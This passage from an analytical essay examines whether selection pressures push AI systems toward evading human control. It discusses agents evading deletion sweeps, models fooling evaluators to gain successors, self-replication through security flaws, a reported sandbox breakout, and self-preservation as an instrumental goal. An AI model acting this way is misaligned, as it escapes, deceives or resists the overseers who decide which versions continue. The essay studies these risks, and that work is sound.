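However, evasive agents can become a larger share of the population without growing in number. If agents double between sweeps and each sweep deletes half of the evasive ones, the number of evasive agents holds steady. If each sweep deletes 60% of them, they die out along with the rest. In general, agents that multiply by a factor *b* between sweeps decline if each sweep deletes more than 1 − 1/*b* of them. The institute reports that Müller and colleagues want human control of reproduction to be absolute. By this arithmetic, less than absolute control is enough, but defenders have to delete a large enough fraction of even the most evasive variant that can arise, and they may not know what that variant is.

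### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich reply that selection produces selfishness only under certain conditions. *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, an essay published by Human Progress, defines an animal as domesticated if humans control its reproduction and feral if it has escaped that control. Dog breeders usually kill a dog that attacks a person, or at least don't breed from it. Competition among dogs to reproduce can therefore be ruthless and still favour gentleness. Boudry and Friederich expect AI systems to be in a similar position as long as people choose which ones to continue.

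They add that AI development differs from textbook natural selection in other ways. Engineers foresee some effects of their changes, redesign whole systems at once, and borrow ideas from competitors, so one system can inherit from several lineages. But these differences alone don't make the outcome safer. If a learner redesigns itself, its own foresight guides the changes and may serve whatever values it already has.

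Müller and colleagues object that nobody controls AI reproduction centrally. Many people copy and modify openly available models, and some select for addictiveness or for the ability to evade filters. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Their different aims make AI systems less likely to converge on one type, just as the different aims of dog breeders have made dogs more varied. This is a good argument against convergence, but it is less reassuring about safety, because a system that criminals have bred to evade filters is still dangerous.

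The two sides also disagree about whether selecting for intelligence makes AI harder to control. Müller and colleagues argue that farmers bred animals for traits such as milk yield, which didn't affect human control, whereas companies select AI systems for cognitive ability, which does. Boudry points to chess programs, which have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. Unlike a chess program, though, an agent with access to computers and money can sometimes improve its score by evading its operators.

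### The exchange of July 2026

In *Reply to Boudry*, their PNAS response to a commentary on their work, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that people can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a system fails disastrously once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has only about a 1% chance of revealing the failure.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that breeders chose dogs by appearance and behaviour for thousands of years without understanding genetics. This shows that domestication can work without knowledge of the mechanism, but one bad dog can do only limited harm. In Harris's model, if a single program can cause a catastrophe, the expected outcome can be terrible even when nearly all programs are close to maximal fitness.

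They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that deception, whether evolved or trained, gives AI systems leverage over people, which the systems could use to gain the ability to replicate. Boudry says that real deception requires something that benefits from it, as a moth's genes benefit when its wing pattern fools a bird. In his view, nothing about a deployed language model's future depends on whether it deceives anyone, and companies train deception away when they find it.

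Harris's result suggests that Boudry's first claim is too strong. If evaluators' opinions influence which version a company copies or trains further, a model that fools the evaluators does gain successors. The second claim is a better defence, because penalties can make deception disadvantageous, but it applies only to deception that companies detect.

### Machinery that maintains itself

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen have developed a more radical argument that does not require a rival system. *Substrate Needs Convergence* summarises the theory, which concerns AI systems that form a fully self-sufficient machine ecosystem, with no need for people to run their mines, factories or power stations. According to the theory, evolutionary pressure to expand will gradually change such a system until it makes the Earth uninhabitable for biological life. Its supporters conclude that nobody can build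 a safe version of such a system.

The argument starts from the fact that hardware wears out, so a lasting system has to keep making new parts. The parts and the code they store will vary, and variants that happen to bring about the conditions for their own production will become more common. Chips and the factories that make them can withstand or require temperatures and chemicals that would kill people. A controller inside the system would have to detect and correct every harmful variant, but it can track only a small fraction of the parts' effects on the world, so some harmful variants would escape correction and spread.

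One reply is that error correction could keep variation close to zero. If a system stores three copies of its goal and each has a one-in-a-million chance of damage, a majority vote goes wrong only about three times in a trillion. Correction also doesn't have to be perfect, since a variant that spreads 1% faster than the standard version still declines if the system removes more than about 1% of the variant's copies per generation.

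Supporters of the theory answer that damaged bits are easier to handle than deliberate changes. They point out that a learning system also changes its code on purpose, and comparing new code with a stored original can't show whether it will have harmful effects years later. Boudry and Friederich raise a similar question about Hendrycks's argument, asking whether variation in AI systems would come mainly from copying errors or from deliberate changes. Error correction is a convincing answer for copying errors, but to handle deliberate changes the system needs a reliable way to judge its own redesigns, which brings back the problem of value drift.

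Another reply is that a single system faces no competition. In the Price equation, the selection term is zero when there are no differences in fitness, so any change in a lone system's values has to come from redesign. Landry and Ellen would say that the system is a population of parts that compete to be reproduced. But if a central controller decides which parts the factories make, parts multiply only if they meet its criteria or go undetected. Proving the theory's claim that control is impossible in principle therefore requires showing that some harmful variant will always spread faster than any controller can remove it. Showing that no controller can track everything isn't enough, because a controller can remove a variant without predicting all its effects.

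### Who sets the test, and whether the learner can change it

Most of this dispute depends on who decides which versions continue and whether the learner can influence that decision. Boudry and Friederich agree that superintelligent systems reproducing without human supervision could gravely endanger society, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Müller and colleagues distinguish breeding by humans from an open ecosystem. The two sides disagree mainly about how near such an ecosystem is.

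Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards open-ended evolution, but Boudry replies that its designers still set the tests. Boudry is right about the present system. But a learner can get around a test without editing it, by fooling the evaluators or copying itself to computers they don't control. The reply in PNAS cites experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting and copied themselves to other machines by exploiting security flaws. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that these abilities did not come from evolution. To start an evolving lineage, the copies would also have to keep finding resources and pass on their differences.

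Harris's theorem holds regardless of who determines *f*. If humans allocate computing resources according to how well programs do useful work, fitness converges to the best reachable performance at that work, or at appearing to do it. If programs obtain resources for themselves, *f* measures how well they do so, and by the same proof fitness converges to the best reachable performance at obtaining them.

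If agents escaped supervision, Boudry would expect a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has continued for decades without catastrophe. That comparison is less reassuring than it looks because, as Boudry and Friederich note, most computer viruses copy themselves without any source of variation, so defenders have had little experience with viruses that evolve.

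Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a way to tell when a system is approaching this point. They would check whether it can create new instances of itself, whether changes to its prompts, memory or code persist in later versions, and whether it has ways of producing such changes. They would also identify what selection pressures act on it and what outside resources, such as cloud computers, it can access. Developers would record the descent of every variant and be able to revoke any variant.

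These checks would detect an evolving lineage but wouldn't by themselves predict its values. A company's own breeding programme could have most of the same features as a population of escaped agents. To forecast which traits either will favour, an assessor would have to measure how much each trait affects the number of successors and determine whether the company can still change that effect.

### Self-preservation as a means and as an end

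Even if selection strongly favours self-preserving behaviour, it may not determine an agent's ultimate goals. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running, because it can't pursue that goal if someone switches it off. This argument, known as instrumental convergence, doesn't depend on natural selection, and Boudry and Friederich set it aside for that reason.

Boudry rejects it for today's systems. He distinguishes the goals of evolved creatures, which hold in every context and come with an urge to survive, from the narrow targets of programmed systems. But "programmed" poorly describes how language models get their dispositions, since fine-tuning on insecure code made some models broadly hostile without anyone requesting it. A reader of Boudry's essay also objected that an agent can act against people's wishes without malice, citing an incident in which agents running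 on OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. If that account is accurate, the incident is evidence that agents can behave dangerously without evolved drives, but it doesn't show what these agents ultimately valued, if anything.

Suppose one agent values its own survival, a second wants stamps and protects itself so it can collect them, and a third wants stamps but never resists deletion. In an environment where others try to delete agents, selection removes the third. It favors neither of the first two as long as they behave alike, so survivors could have any goal that leads to the same precautions.

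The first two agents behave differently only when survival and stamps conflict, for example when an agent could obtain a huge collection by giving up its own future. If each stamp collector faces such a choice in one generation out of 100 and loses half its successors as a result, stamp collectors will average 0.5% fewer successors per generation than agents that value survival for its own sake. Starting from equal numbers, stamp collectors would make up about 8% of the population after 500 generations and 0.7% after 1,000. If conflicts were 100 times rarer, they would still make up almost 49% after 1,000. Selection for an ultimate goal can therefore be far slower than selection for the behaviour that serves it.

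Human evaluators face the same ambiguity. They might keep one model that values being helpful and another that is helpful only because it expects developers to keep helpful versions. Running the same tests for more generations wouldn't distinguish the two models. The evaluators would need a test in which the model must choose between helping someone and improving its own chances of being kept.
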